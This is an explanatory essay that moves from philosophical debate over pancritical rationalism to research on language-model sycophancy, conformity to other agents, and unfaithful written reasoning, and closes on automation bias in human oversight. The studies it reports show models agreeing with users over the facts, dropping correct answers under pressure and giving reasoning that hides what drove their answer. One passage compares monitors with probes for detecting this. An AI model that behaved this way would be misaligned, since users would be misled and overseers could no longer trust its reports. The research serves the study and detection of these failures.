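If A is the claim that every position is open to criticism, and B is the claim that A is open to criticism, then A implies B, because A is itself a position. If someone showed that B is false, A would be false too. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising A, so A would be open to criticism and B would be true. Any successful attack on B would therefore prove B. That seems to put B beyond criticism, in which case A is false, because B is also a position.

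Bartley compared this to the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false", and hoped that the same logical tools would deal with both. Post objected that whether people can criticise a claim depends partly on what they know and what techniques they have, which those tools don't address.

The philosopher Miloš Taliga has a simpler solution. The paradox assumes that criticising a claim means showing it is false, but people can also criticise true claims, just as a prosecutor can argue against an innocent defendant. If "open to criticism" means only that people can work out a claim's consequences and compare them with what they value, such as truth, then B can be both true and open to criticism.

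Cíntora agrees that this removes the paradox, but thinks it makes rationality too easy to achieve. A present-day creationist might read Genesis literally, know the evidence against that reading, and answer each objection by inventing a new assumption to meet it. His standards allow this because they rank agreement with the Bible above everything else. He has listened to criticism, and by his standards his belief has survived it, so he would seem to count as rational.

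Taliga (2026), in *On Comprehensively Critical Rationalism, Relativism, and Fake Criticism*, replies that the creationist only pretends to criticise his belief. Real criticism tries to refute a view, and it depends on values such as truth, fairness to opponents and a willingness to admit error. This is sensible, but it means that rationality requires the right standards as well as openness to criticism. The creationist can then ask who decided which standards are right.

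His procedure is flawed because he would have defended his belief against any objection, whether or not the belief was true. The belief's survival is therefore no evidence for it.

Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, asks what would happen if someone refuted pancritical rationalism. Bartley allowed for this possibility, comparing it to a democracy voting to abolish itself. But a pancritical rationalist is supposed to accept every criticism tentatively, ready to reconsider it later. If she accepts a refutation of pancritical rationalism, she gives up the practice of reconsidering, so she can't hold the refutation tentatively. According to Hauptli, pancritical rationalists must either accept that some criticism isn't tentative, keep their method even after a successful criticism, or admit that nobody can criticise the method, and each option limits criticism.

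*No dilemma for pancritical rationalism* (2009), a published reply, maintains that this argument has two gaps. The argument does seem too quick, because someone who learns that not everything can be open to criticism needn't stop criticising. She could decide that nearly everything should be open to criticism, and keep reconsidering the refutation along with her other beliefs.

### Can reason justify itself?

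Harvey Siegel, a philosopher of education, thinks that reason justifies itself. Anyone who seriously asks "Why be rational?" is asking for a reason, so she already accepts that reasons count. Siegel therefore thinks that rationalists don't need Popper's faith or Bartley's retreat from justification.

In *Can Rationality Justify Itself?*, Fennell (2003) agrees that someone who argues against reason commits a performative contradiction: what she does conflicts with what she says. But this shows only that one kind of opponent can't win, not that reason is justified. Fennell is more concerned about students who never ask for reasons because they are cynical, tired or haven't been taught to.

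Siegel answers that a reason can have authority whether or not anyone recognises it. If God were the authority on right and wrong, he would still be the authority in a community of atheists. Fennell finds it peculiar to say that an argument had force before anyone recognised it.

Siegel and Fennell may be talking about different things. Nora's headache-free morning after the breadcrumbs was evidence against her belief even before she found out that she had eaten them, and it would still be evidence if she had dismissed it. In this sense, Siegel is right that evidence doesn't depend on anyone recognizing it. But the evidence can't make Nora care about it, so Fennell is right that teachers need more than arguments to get students to heed reasons.

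Using reason to argue against reason isn't always a mistake. Miller distinguishes begging the question (assuming what you set out to prove) from assuming a view to show that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose the last page of an almanac states that everything in the almanac is unreliable. We can point this out to someone who trusts the almanac, even if we don't trust it ourselves. Similarly, a sceptic can use the standards of reason, without accepting them, to argue that they don't meet their own requirements, as Popper did with the principle about unsupported assumptions.

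The sceptic is inconsistent if she adds that people should therefore rely on faith. By saying "therefore", she asks them to accept a conclusion because of an argument, but she has just told them not to trust arguments.

Someone who stays silent avoids all this. If Nora just shrugs at the neurologist, she hasn't contradicted herself, because she hasn't claimed anything.

### Three kinds of escape

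Nora's shrug may seem to put her out of the neurologist's reach, which could mean three things. She might be impossible to persuade. She might be consistent by her own standards. Or she might be beyond assessment by others, so that nobody could properly judge her beliefs by their evidence, consistency and record of being right.

| Position | Impossible to persuade? | Consistent by its own standards? | Beyond assessment by others? |
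|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition or tradition works better | No, if the person will look at results | Yes, if the results bear it out | No |
| Fideism | Often | Yes, if it doesn't rely on arguments it has rejected | No, though a faith that predicts nothing has little record to judge |
| Relativism about standards | Not necessarily | Only if the relativist claims no special status for relativism | No |
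| Usefulness above truth | No, if the person cares what is useful | Only if she cares about the truth of claims about usefulness | No |
| Silence | Yes, if the person ignores every argument | Yes, since she claims nothing | No, if she has beliefs and acts on them |

Agassi (1981), in *Rationality and the tu quoque argument*, doubts that a thoughtful person can deliberately become impossible to persuade, because anyone able to face the choice between reason and lifelong commitment can't return to her earlier innocence. But people can sometimes do it without returning to innocence, by joining a group that keeps dissenters away and letting their doubts fade.

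Consistency is more of an achievement, but a person can be consistent and wrong about nearly everything. Suppose Ivo gets tomorrow's weather from his dreams and says that evidence doesn't interest him. Every evening he announces with complete certainty either that it will rain or that it won't. Over 100 days it rains on 30, and Ivo is right on 58. We can score him with the squared penalty from Omar's case, so that each certain forecast costs 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. His average penalty is 0.42. Someone who ignored the dreams and gave a 30% chance of rain every evening would have an average penalty of

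0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Ivo can refuse to look at these figures without contradicting himself, but his dreams are still a bad guide to the weather. Rowbottom and Bueno (2009) similarly suggest in *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* that some procedures may track the truth even if their users can't justify believing that they do. If so, they argue, a critical person is better off than a dogmatist.

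Silence doesn't prevent assessment either, because people show what they believe by what they do. A man who walks onto a frozen lake evidently believes that the ice will hold him, and that belief can be badly wrong even if he never states it. Only someone with no beliefs would leave nothing to assess. Some ancient sceptics tried to live without beliefs, hoping for peace of mind.

A faith that makes no predictions is harder to judge than Ivo's dreams, but we can sometimes judge the method behind it. Suppose the members of ten equally large communities adopt their parents' religion, and the ten religions contradict one another. At most one of the religions is true, so this method leads at most 10% of these people to the truth. We can work this out without knowing which religion is true, if any is. It doesn't show that a particular believer is wrong, and she may have other evidence, but her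 upbringing alone gives her little reason for confidence.

If Nora is instead a relativist, she holds that the neurologist's standards are as good as her own, so she has no grounds to object when the neurologist uses them to judge her belief. She could avoid contradiction by saying that relativism is true only by her own standards, but then she has given nobody else a reason to accept it.

It is also hard to keep putting usefulness above truth. Some people who started out in the online rationalist community now favour what they call metarationality or postrationality. They argue that nobody can establish a standard of truth without assuming one, so people must choose standards by how well they serve some purpose. Evidence is usually best for predicting things, but a compelling story may sometimes do more to bring about the world people want. But whether something serves a purpose is itself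 a question of fact. Nora's belief is good for her only if its comfort outweighs the lost toast and the risk of missing a real illness, and she needs evidence to find that out. Agassi raises much the same objection to pragmatism, arguing that we need some rational way to decide which ideas are useful.

### Whose standards?

A determined anti-rationalist will say that outside assessment begs the question. Ivo never agreed to judge methods by counting their correct forecasts, and he can cite last night's dream, in which he learned that his dreams are accurate. He can argue that if rationalists may use reason to defend reason, he may use dreams to defend dreams. Any defence of logic or of learning from past experience is circular in the same way, a problem philosophers call epistemic circularity.

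Cíntora thinks rationalists can't fully answer this. Even a criticism of argument must use arguments, so the value of argument looks very much like a dogma. According to Cíntora, the choice between Popper, who admitted this assumption was a dogma, and Bartley, who would call it rational, may be a matter of taste.

But some circular tests are much better than others. Ivo could have dreamed that his dreams are accurate whether or not they were, so that dream is no evidence that they are. Counting how many of his forecasts came true could have shown that his dreams were accurate or that they weren't. The count depends on eyesight and memory, which nobody can check without using them, but such checks can also reveal errors. Sextus used the oar that looks bent in water to cast doubt on the senses, but people discovered the illusion by looking at oars out of the water. Ivo also trusts his eyes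 when he looks out of the window to see whether it is raining.

Ivo could reject this reasoning too, and no argument will force him to accept it. That matters if the aim is to persuade him, but assessments are often meant for someone else. A farmer deciding whether to plan her harvest around his dreams already accepts that correct forecasts are better than incorrect ones, so she can use the count to answer her question without assuming anything she doubts.

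Taliga argues instead that begging the question is a fault in attempts to justify something, and that critical rationalists don't claim to justify their standards. Taliga compares criticism to chess, which nobody can play without following the rules. The comparison doesn't help much, because Ivo is free not to play. Taliga's account of how people can criticise values from the inside is more useful. They can point out that promoting a value may have the opposite of the intended effect, achieve nothing, or endanger something else that the same person values.

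Almost every anti-rationalist is open to criticism of this kind, because almost everyone has aims that depend on the facts. Nora wants fewer headaches, and Ivo wants to know when to take an umbrella. Even a man who would rather shoot than argue needs to know whether his gun is loaded, and he finds out by checking. A critic can start from these aims and the standards people already use in pursuing them.

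The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defined rationality as the intelligent pursuit of appropriate ends, and tried to justify it on practical grounds. Siegel (1992), in *Rescher on the Justification of Rationality*, argues that the justification succeeds, but only if we don't understand it as a practical one. Siegel has a point, since anyone trying to show that reason serves our aims must give good reasons for thinking so. Shared aims therefore can't be the ultimate justification for reason, though they do give the critic and the anti-rationalist a starting point for discussion.

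They also don't cover every belief. If Susan most wants to keep her friends, her belief that climate change is bunk serves that aim well. Others can still tell her that the belief is false and that the evidence is against it, but they can't use her friendships to show her that she ought to care.

Stump (2023), in *Pragmatism Versus Social Construction*, defends a position between treating some standards as absolute and treating all of them as equal. On this view, experience can lead to objective judgements without becoming a new absolute standard. Shahram Shahryari objects that people at either extreme can also admit they might be wrong. That is true, but we can prefer the 30% forecast to Ivo's dreams without an absolute standard, as long as we agree about what it means for a forecast to come true.

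### When tradition or intuition wins

None of this favours explicit reasoning in advance. For most of the history of medicine, Alexander writes, learned doctors believed in bloodletting and the four humours, while village healers generally did reasonable things with herbs. A fair trial might well have shown that the healers' treatments worked better, even if the healers couldn't explain their methods and had no interest in the trial. A patient who knew of such a result would have had good reason to trust the healer over the doctor.

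But a good record in familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. A tradition contains answers to problems that earlier generations faced, and if no one can explain why it works, it is hard to know when it will stop working. The doctors' theories were wrong, but Alexander thinks having theories at all was an advance, because people could build on them. He doubts we would otherwise have modern medicine, which does better than the healers most of the time.

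## Do language models change their answers for approval?

People's approval may have shaped a language model's answers, even though the model has no friends to lose. If Nora shows a chatbot her headache record and asks whether bread is to blame, it could point out that headaches often ease by themselves, or congratulate her on finding the cause. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. They disagree about what causes it.

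### Where approval could enter

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then trains on example requests paired with good answers. The third stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked the preferred answer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Some developers add a fourth stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as maths problems.

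A bias toward approval could enter at any stage of training. The text contains many conversations in which people politely agree with each other, the example answers may be warm and encouraging, and the people who compare answers may prefer the one that takes the user's side. Unlike Kunda's coffee drinkers, who wished that caffeine were harmless, a chatbot could be sycophantic without wanting anything, just because training made agreeable answers more likely.

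Researchers can test for sycophancy by changing what the user seems to want to hear while keeping the question the same. But a user's opinion can also be evidence, so a small shift towards it isn't always a fault.

### How a mild preference could grow

Most researchers have blamed preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how it could happen in two steps. In the first, the reward model learns from the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that

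chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a user states something false, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. To match this preference, the reward model has to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

In the second step, training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

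new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant

where β measures how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, this becomes

odds of agreeing after = odds of agreeing before × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^β

The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the raters' preference in place of the likelihood ratio. A model that agreed with the false claim 30% of the time before training will agree 39% of the time if β is 1 and 68% if β is 4. If the raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, a β of 4 would have cut agreement to 8%. Under this equation, a model that never agreed with false claims before training would not start to agree with them afterward.

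The share of comparisons that agreement wins can be a misleading guide to whether training will increase agreement. Suppose raters prefer nine of ten agreeing answers to the correction by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is grovelling, by 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than the correction. Very gentle training would therefore reduce agreement, but stronger training would increase it, because the grovelling answer would disappear and the other nine would become more common.

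Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

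This supports the second step, but the evidence is not very independent, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. It is weaker evidence for the first step, because they didn't measure what human raters prefer. On most questions the correction received the higher reward, so preference training could easily make a model less sycophantic overall. However, the one model they compared before and after RLHF became more sycophantic.

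### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on every copy of three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objects. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports, so a neutral model would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The social test measures how often a model's advice validates the user, avoids being direct or accepts a doubtful premise.

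| Test | Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
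| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Training on example answers alone had already brought every score to at least 92% of its level after preference training. The largest late rise was in OLMo's opinion score and came from the final training stage, which rewards checkable answers.

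The 92% figure slightly overstates the importance of the early stages because it is measured from zero instead of from neutral. Tülu's opinion score was 34.8 points above neutral after training on example answers and 42.0 points above neutral after preference training, so the early stages still account for 83% of the final difference from neutral.

The pushback scores are harder to interpret. They were highest in the copies that had been trained only to predict text, and not yet to be helpful or pleasant. Perhaps those copies didn't stick to any answer for long, in which case a high score has little to do with approval.

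Raters' approval may also have influenced small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example answers were written by more advanced models that had already been through preference training. A small model that copies those answers could pick up the advanced models' sycophancy before anyone compares two of its own answers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same OLMo model in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as telling it to admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after training on example answers and 32% of the time after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3 points over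 the preference training stage.

The two results probably differ because the teams used different tests. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, up to ones that cited sources, and the model dropped most of its correct answers even before preference training. Blank and colleagues used milder objections, which left more room for that rate to rise. For Tülu, both teams found that the developers' preference training slightly reduced the problem.

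Blank and colleagues then searched OLMo's training data for the source of this behaviour and found no example of a model giving way to a user's objection. Only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs contained a factual correction by the user. In about half of the pairs, the developers had labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's. The large model dropped correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo somehow picked up this difference from answers on unrelated subjects. After training on only these pairs, the rate of dropping correct answers was 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

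Across 15 such pairings, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of OLMo's rise, so the contrast between the answers matters. This weakens another argument by Yang and colleagues, that example answers must matter more because models see 7 to 43 times as many of them.

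In this case, preference training made a model more sycophantic even though no person had preferred a sycophantic answer. So preference training can cause sycophancy even when users' taste for flattery isn't the reason.

### When do raters reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined people's choices in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website voted between two models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to capture a range of values. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was and judged whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

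| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the example above. But many of the claims were valid, and people should prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is appropriate. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most when someone had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. These voters may have been judging disputes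 of their own, though the data don't establish this.

Some developers use an AI judge instead of people to compare answers, but this can still reward answers that seek approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. A small model trained on instructions that stressed such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions stressed the opposite values. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to show it. Results were mixed for 20 values picked at random.

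Approval can also matter after training. Many chatbots keep notes about each user, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph user profile before claims that were written to suit that user and needed some correction or qualification. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. Even without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. A user's dislike of being contradicted is no evidence that a claim is true, so this difference comes closer to changing an answer for approval than anything in the training data.

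### Pressure from other models

Developers increasingly have several models discuss a problem and settle on an answer. This puts a model in a similar position to Asch's students. Researchers can try to read the model's internal activity to find out whether it has been persuaded or is only going along with the group.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, did this with questions that need an unspoken middle step. Suppose a model is asked which country Marie Curie was born in. It can work this out by going from Curie to Warsaw and from Warsaw to Poland. After it answers "Poland", three scripted agents all answer "Austria", and the model has to answer again. Nobody mentions Warsaw. Ni and Zou ask whether Warsaw is still present in the model's internal activity if it now answers "Austria".

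To find out, Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity inside a model into words the model is disposed to produce. They counted how often the original middle step was among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of well over 100,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated place was. A result of 0 means only that the middle step made the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place did. The middle step could still be further down the list. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

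| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Reading in those that switched | Switched when first answer was hidden | Reading in those that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the switched answers often still kept the premise of the first answer. When the first answer was hidden, this was true of all four. The smallest Qwen model looks very independent at 8%, but only when it can see its earlier answer, so its resistance seems to come largely from consistency with its own text.

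Ni and Zou also strengthened the original middle step inside models that had switched answers. In the two Qwen models, this brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place instead. They think the Qwen results look like public compliance without private acceptance. Strengthening the original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

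They add that a represented premise is not a belief. On Levy's account, a genuine belief guides what someone does whenever it is relevant, and here the premise did not guide the one answer it was relevant to. A person who privately thinks "Poland" but says "Austria" could still act on her private view later, for instance by betting on it, whereas a model may just compute "Warsaw" whenever it reads a question about Curie, whatever it then answers. In the first round of free debate, counting the answers that the models' internal activity favoured was no more accurate than counting the answers they gave.

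A low reading is even harder to interpret. When Ni and Zou told the models to give a wrong answer, without trying to persuade them, the reading fell close to 0 in three of the four. So Llama's reading of 0.03 doesn't show that the other agents had persuaded it.

### Is the pressure social?

Models may change their answers under apparent peer pressure for reasons that have very little to do with peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) followed a model's answer with six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and varied only who seemed to be speaking. Six small models dropped 79.4% of their correct answers when the lines came from a panel of experts, 57.4% when they came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 66.5% when the lines had no speaker and just repeated "The answer is B". When the models were only asked to check their answer, they dropped 10.3%.

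Six bare assertions of the right answer also corrected 63.1% of the models' mistakes. This looks more like people's tendency to believe repeated claims than like a wish to fit in. Ni and Zou acknowledge that repetition may explain part of their result, since their scripted agents repeated one sentence word for word.

There are also some signs that models conform for social reasons. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed some discussions in which participants aim for accuracy and others in which they aim to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models tested conformed in both kinds of discussion, and the two kinds of conformity seemed to involve different internal activity. In the second kind, a model may follow the group because the set-up invites it to play someone who wants to be accepted.

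The studies above mostly used small models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested also conformed, but mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. The models hardly moved towards distant answers, and ten other participants often had no more effect than five. A sensible person would treat other people's opinions on a close call in roughly the same way. But a series of small, plausible steps could still lead a model far from its original answer.

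Experiments with meaningless group labels give better evidence that the source of an answer matters. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 models answer questions after seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. Models assigned to Group Blue followed a Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a Green majority 4.2% of the time. A group's colour has no bearing on whether its answer is right, so this difference is not a response to evidence.

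Other labels had similar effects. The rate averaged 16.7% for the model's own group and 7.6% for the other group when groups were defined by colour, model family, or whether members were AIs or humans. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study of people in which the corresponding rates were 58% and 8%, with 32% when nobody mentioned groups. The models therefore conformed to the other group about as rarely as people did, but conformed to their own group much less often. A human majority had about the same effect as an unlabelled one, so the models weren't resisting humans in particular.

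Models and people differ most in how they react to an ally. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when one participant from the other group gave the right answer, the models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer (21.4%). In a team of models from different companies, a model that points out a mistake might therefore make the others more likely to accept it.

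### What written reasoning leaves out

Most of these effects shrank when Soffer and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and group membership made little further difference. If the reasoning also showed what each answer was based on, anyone could read it to see whether approval or repetition had influenced the answer.

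In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a formatting tag that marked an option as correct. They counted a model's reasoning as motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present. Models often argued for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. The filled-in answer changed the most answers and the formatting tag the fewest.

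"Motivated" is slightly misleading here, since nothing suggests that the models wanted the hinted option to be right. Following an expert's suggestion can even be reasonable, but the written reasoning gives the reader the wrong idea of what the answer depends on. Similarly, Nora could defend her belief with her old food diary, but nobody could learn from it what would change her mind.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then compared two ways of detecting these cases, leaving out responses that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a formatting tag. One was a monitor, a small OpenAI model that used the whole text to classify whether the hint had changed the answer. The other was a probe, a statistical tool trained to make the same classification from the internal activity of the model being tested. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor did with the full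 text. A probe applied at the end did better than the monitor, clearly for two of the models and slightly for the third.

The probes could also predict whether a hint would change the answer before any reasoning appeared, with scores from 65% to 82%. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen case where the hint changed the answer above a randomly chosen other case, so guessing gives 50%. This suggests that a model has sometimes more or less settled on its answer before it starts to argue for it. In one set of questions, a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end.

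The comparison favoured the probes, which had trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor had only a description of the hint. The probes may also have scored well by picking up signs that the hinted option was wrong, without detecting the hint's influence. A model usually gets a question right without a hint, so a hint that changes its answer usually points to a wrong option. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether the probes would work on influences less obvious than a planted hint.

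So written reasoning can improve an answer and still be a poor record of what produced it. Hu and Qu also found that models rarely mentioned the repeated assertions when explaining why they changed their answers.

### Human studies rerun on models

If models rationalise, they might also share people's political biases. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four American studies on ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and the parties' positions on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. The other three studies covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts, and varied factors such as how divided the parties were. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, mostly without assigning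 them a personality or a party. They call the models used this way "base" models, though all of them were fully trained chatbots.

The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by how people responded and by how a model responded, then measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. The best match was 0.53, most were below 0.35, and several were negative. Many models also refused to give opinions, so only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared on all four studies. Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't answer often enough on any of them.

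The mismatch is only weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. A chatbot without a party has no loyalty to arouse, so we shouldn't expect a reminder that it will have to justify its affiliation to do much. The rankings depend on how persuasive the arguments were to the models, as well as on any motive. None of the four studies varied what the user wanted to hear, although doing so changed models' answers in the sycophancy experiments.

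Pate and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models did show something like human motivated reasoning when given a political affiliation or a professional role. But when Pate and colleagues gave models the demographic profiles of the people in one of the four studies, the models' answers still didn't match the human ones. A model's political bias may therefore depend a lot on the persona it is asked to adopt.

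The models also differed from people in how closely their support for a policy matched their ratings of the arguments on each side. In the two studies that asked for these ratings, the match was very close for people (0.79 and 0.90 on the same scale). No model scored as high in either study, and most scored much lower. The models may be worse at forming an opinion from arguments. But people often rate an argument as strong because they like its conclusion, as the coffee drinkers did, and that would produce a close match too.

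## What sways the people and models that oversee AI?

A model's sycophancy does less harm if an overseer, which can be a person or a model, checks its work and accepts or rejects it before anyone relies on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and they warn that it fails easily. Overseers can miss errors, add their own, or be responsible for preventing harm without having the power to prevent it.

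Suppose Nora's neurologist asks an AI system to read forty studies, and it concludes that bread rarely causes headaches. The neurologist could read the studies herself if she had a free week, but if she has only ten minutes, she has to judge the report by how careful it looks, whether colleagues or other models agree with it, and what she already thought about bread. If 95% of the system's correct reports and 90% of its mistaken ones look careful, then the report's careful appearance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and should barely change her credence.

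### Relying on the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The neurologist would make an error of omission if the system didn't mention that one of Nora's pills can cause headaches and she didn't think to look.

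Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so these results don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

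Following good advice is sensible, so it is hard to say how much of this reliance is a mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used advice that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In another, people who could consult the AI were right less often than people without it (10% of the time versus 28%) but were more confident on average (76 out of 100 versus 30).

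Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. When reminded of this before every question, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, and answered correctly 16% of the time, up from 11%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments. Whether people had to ask for the AI's advice or saw it automatically made little difference.

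Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But the confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, in which people kept the same threshold and the advice made them more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that relying on the advice can't be sensible delegation, since it was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and may have found chatbots good at trivia before. They may have wrongly assumed that a chatbot that can correctly name a film's director will also be right about the colour of the turtle.

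People also tend to accept AI output more readily when it is harder to check or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. It also reports that seeing the system's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in bad advice.

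People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in only 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them more sceptical of bad advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice.

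To identify automation bias in a single case, researchers need to know what the person would have thought without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a measure that uses the person's first judgment for this, counting only cases where they were right at first and then switched to match the AI's wrong output.

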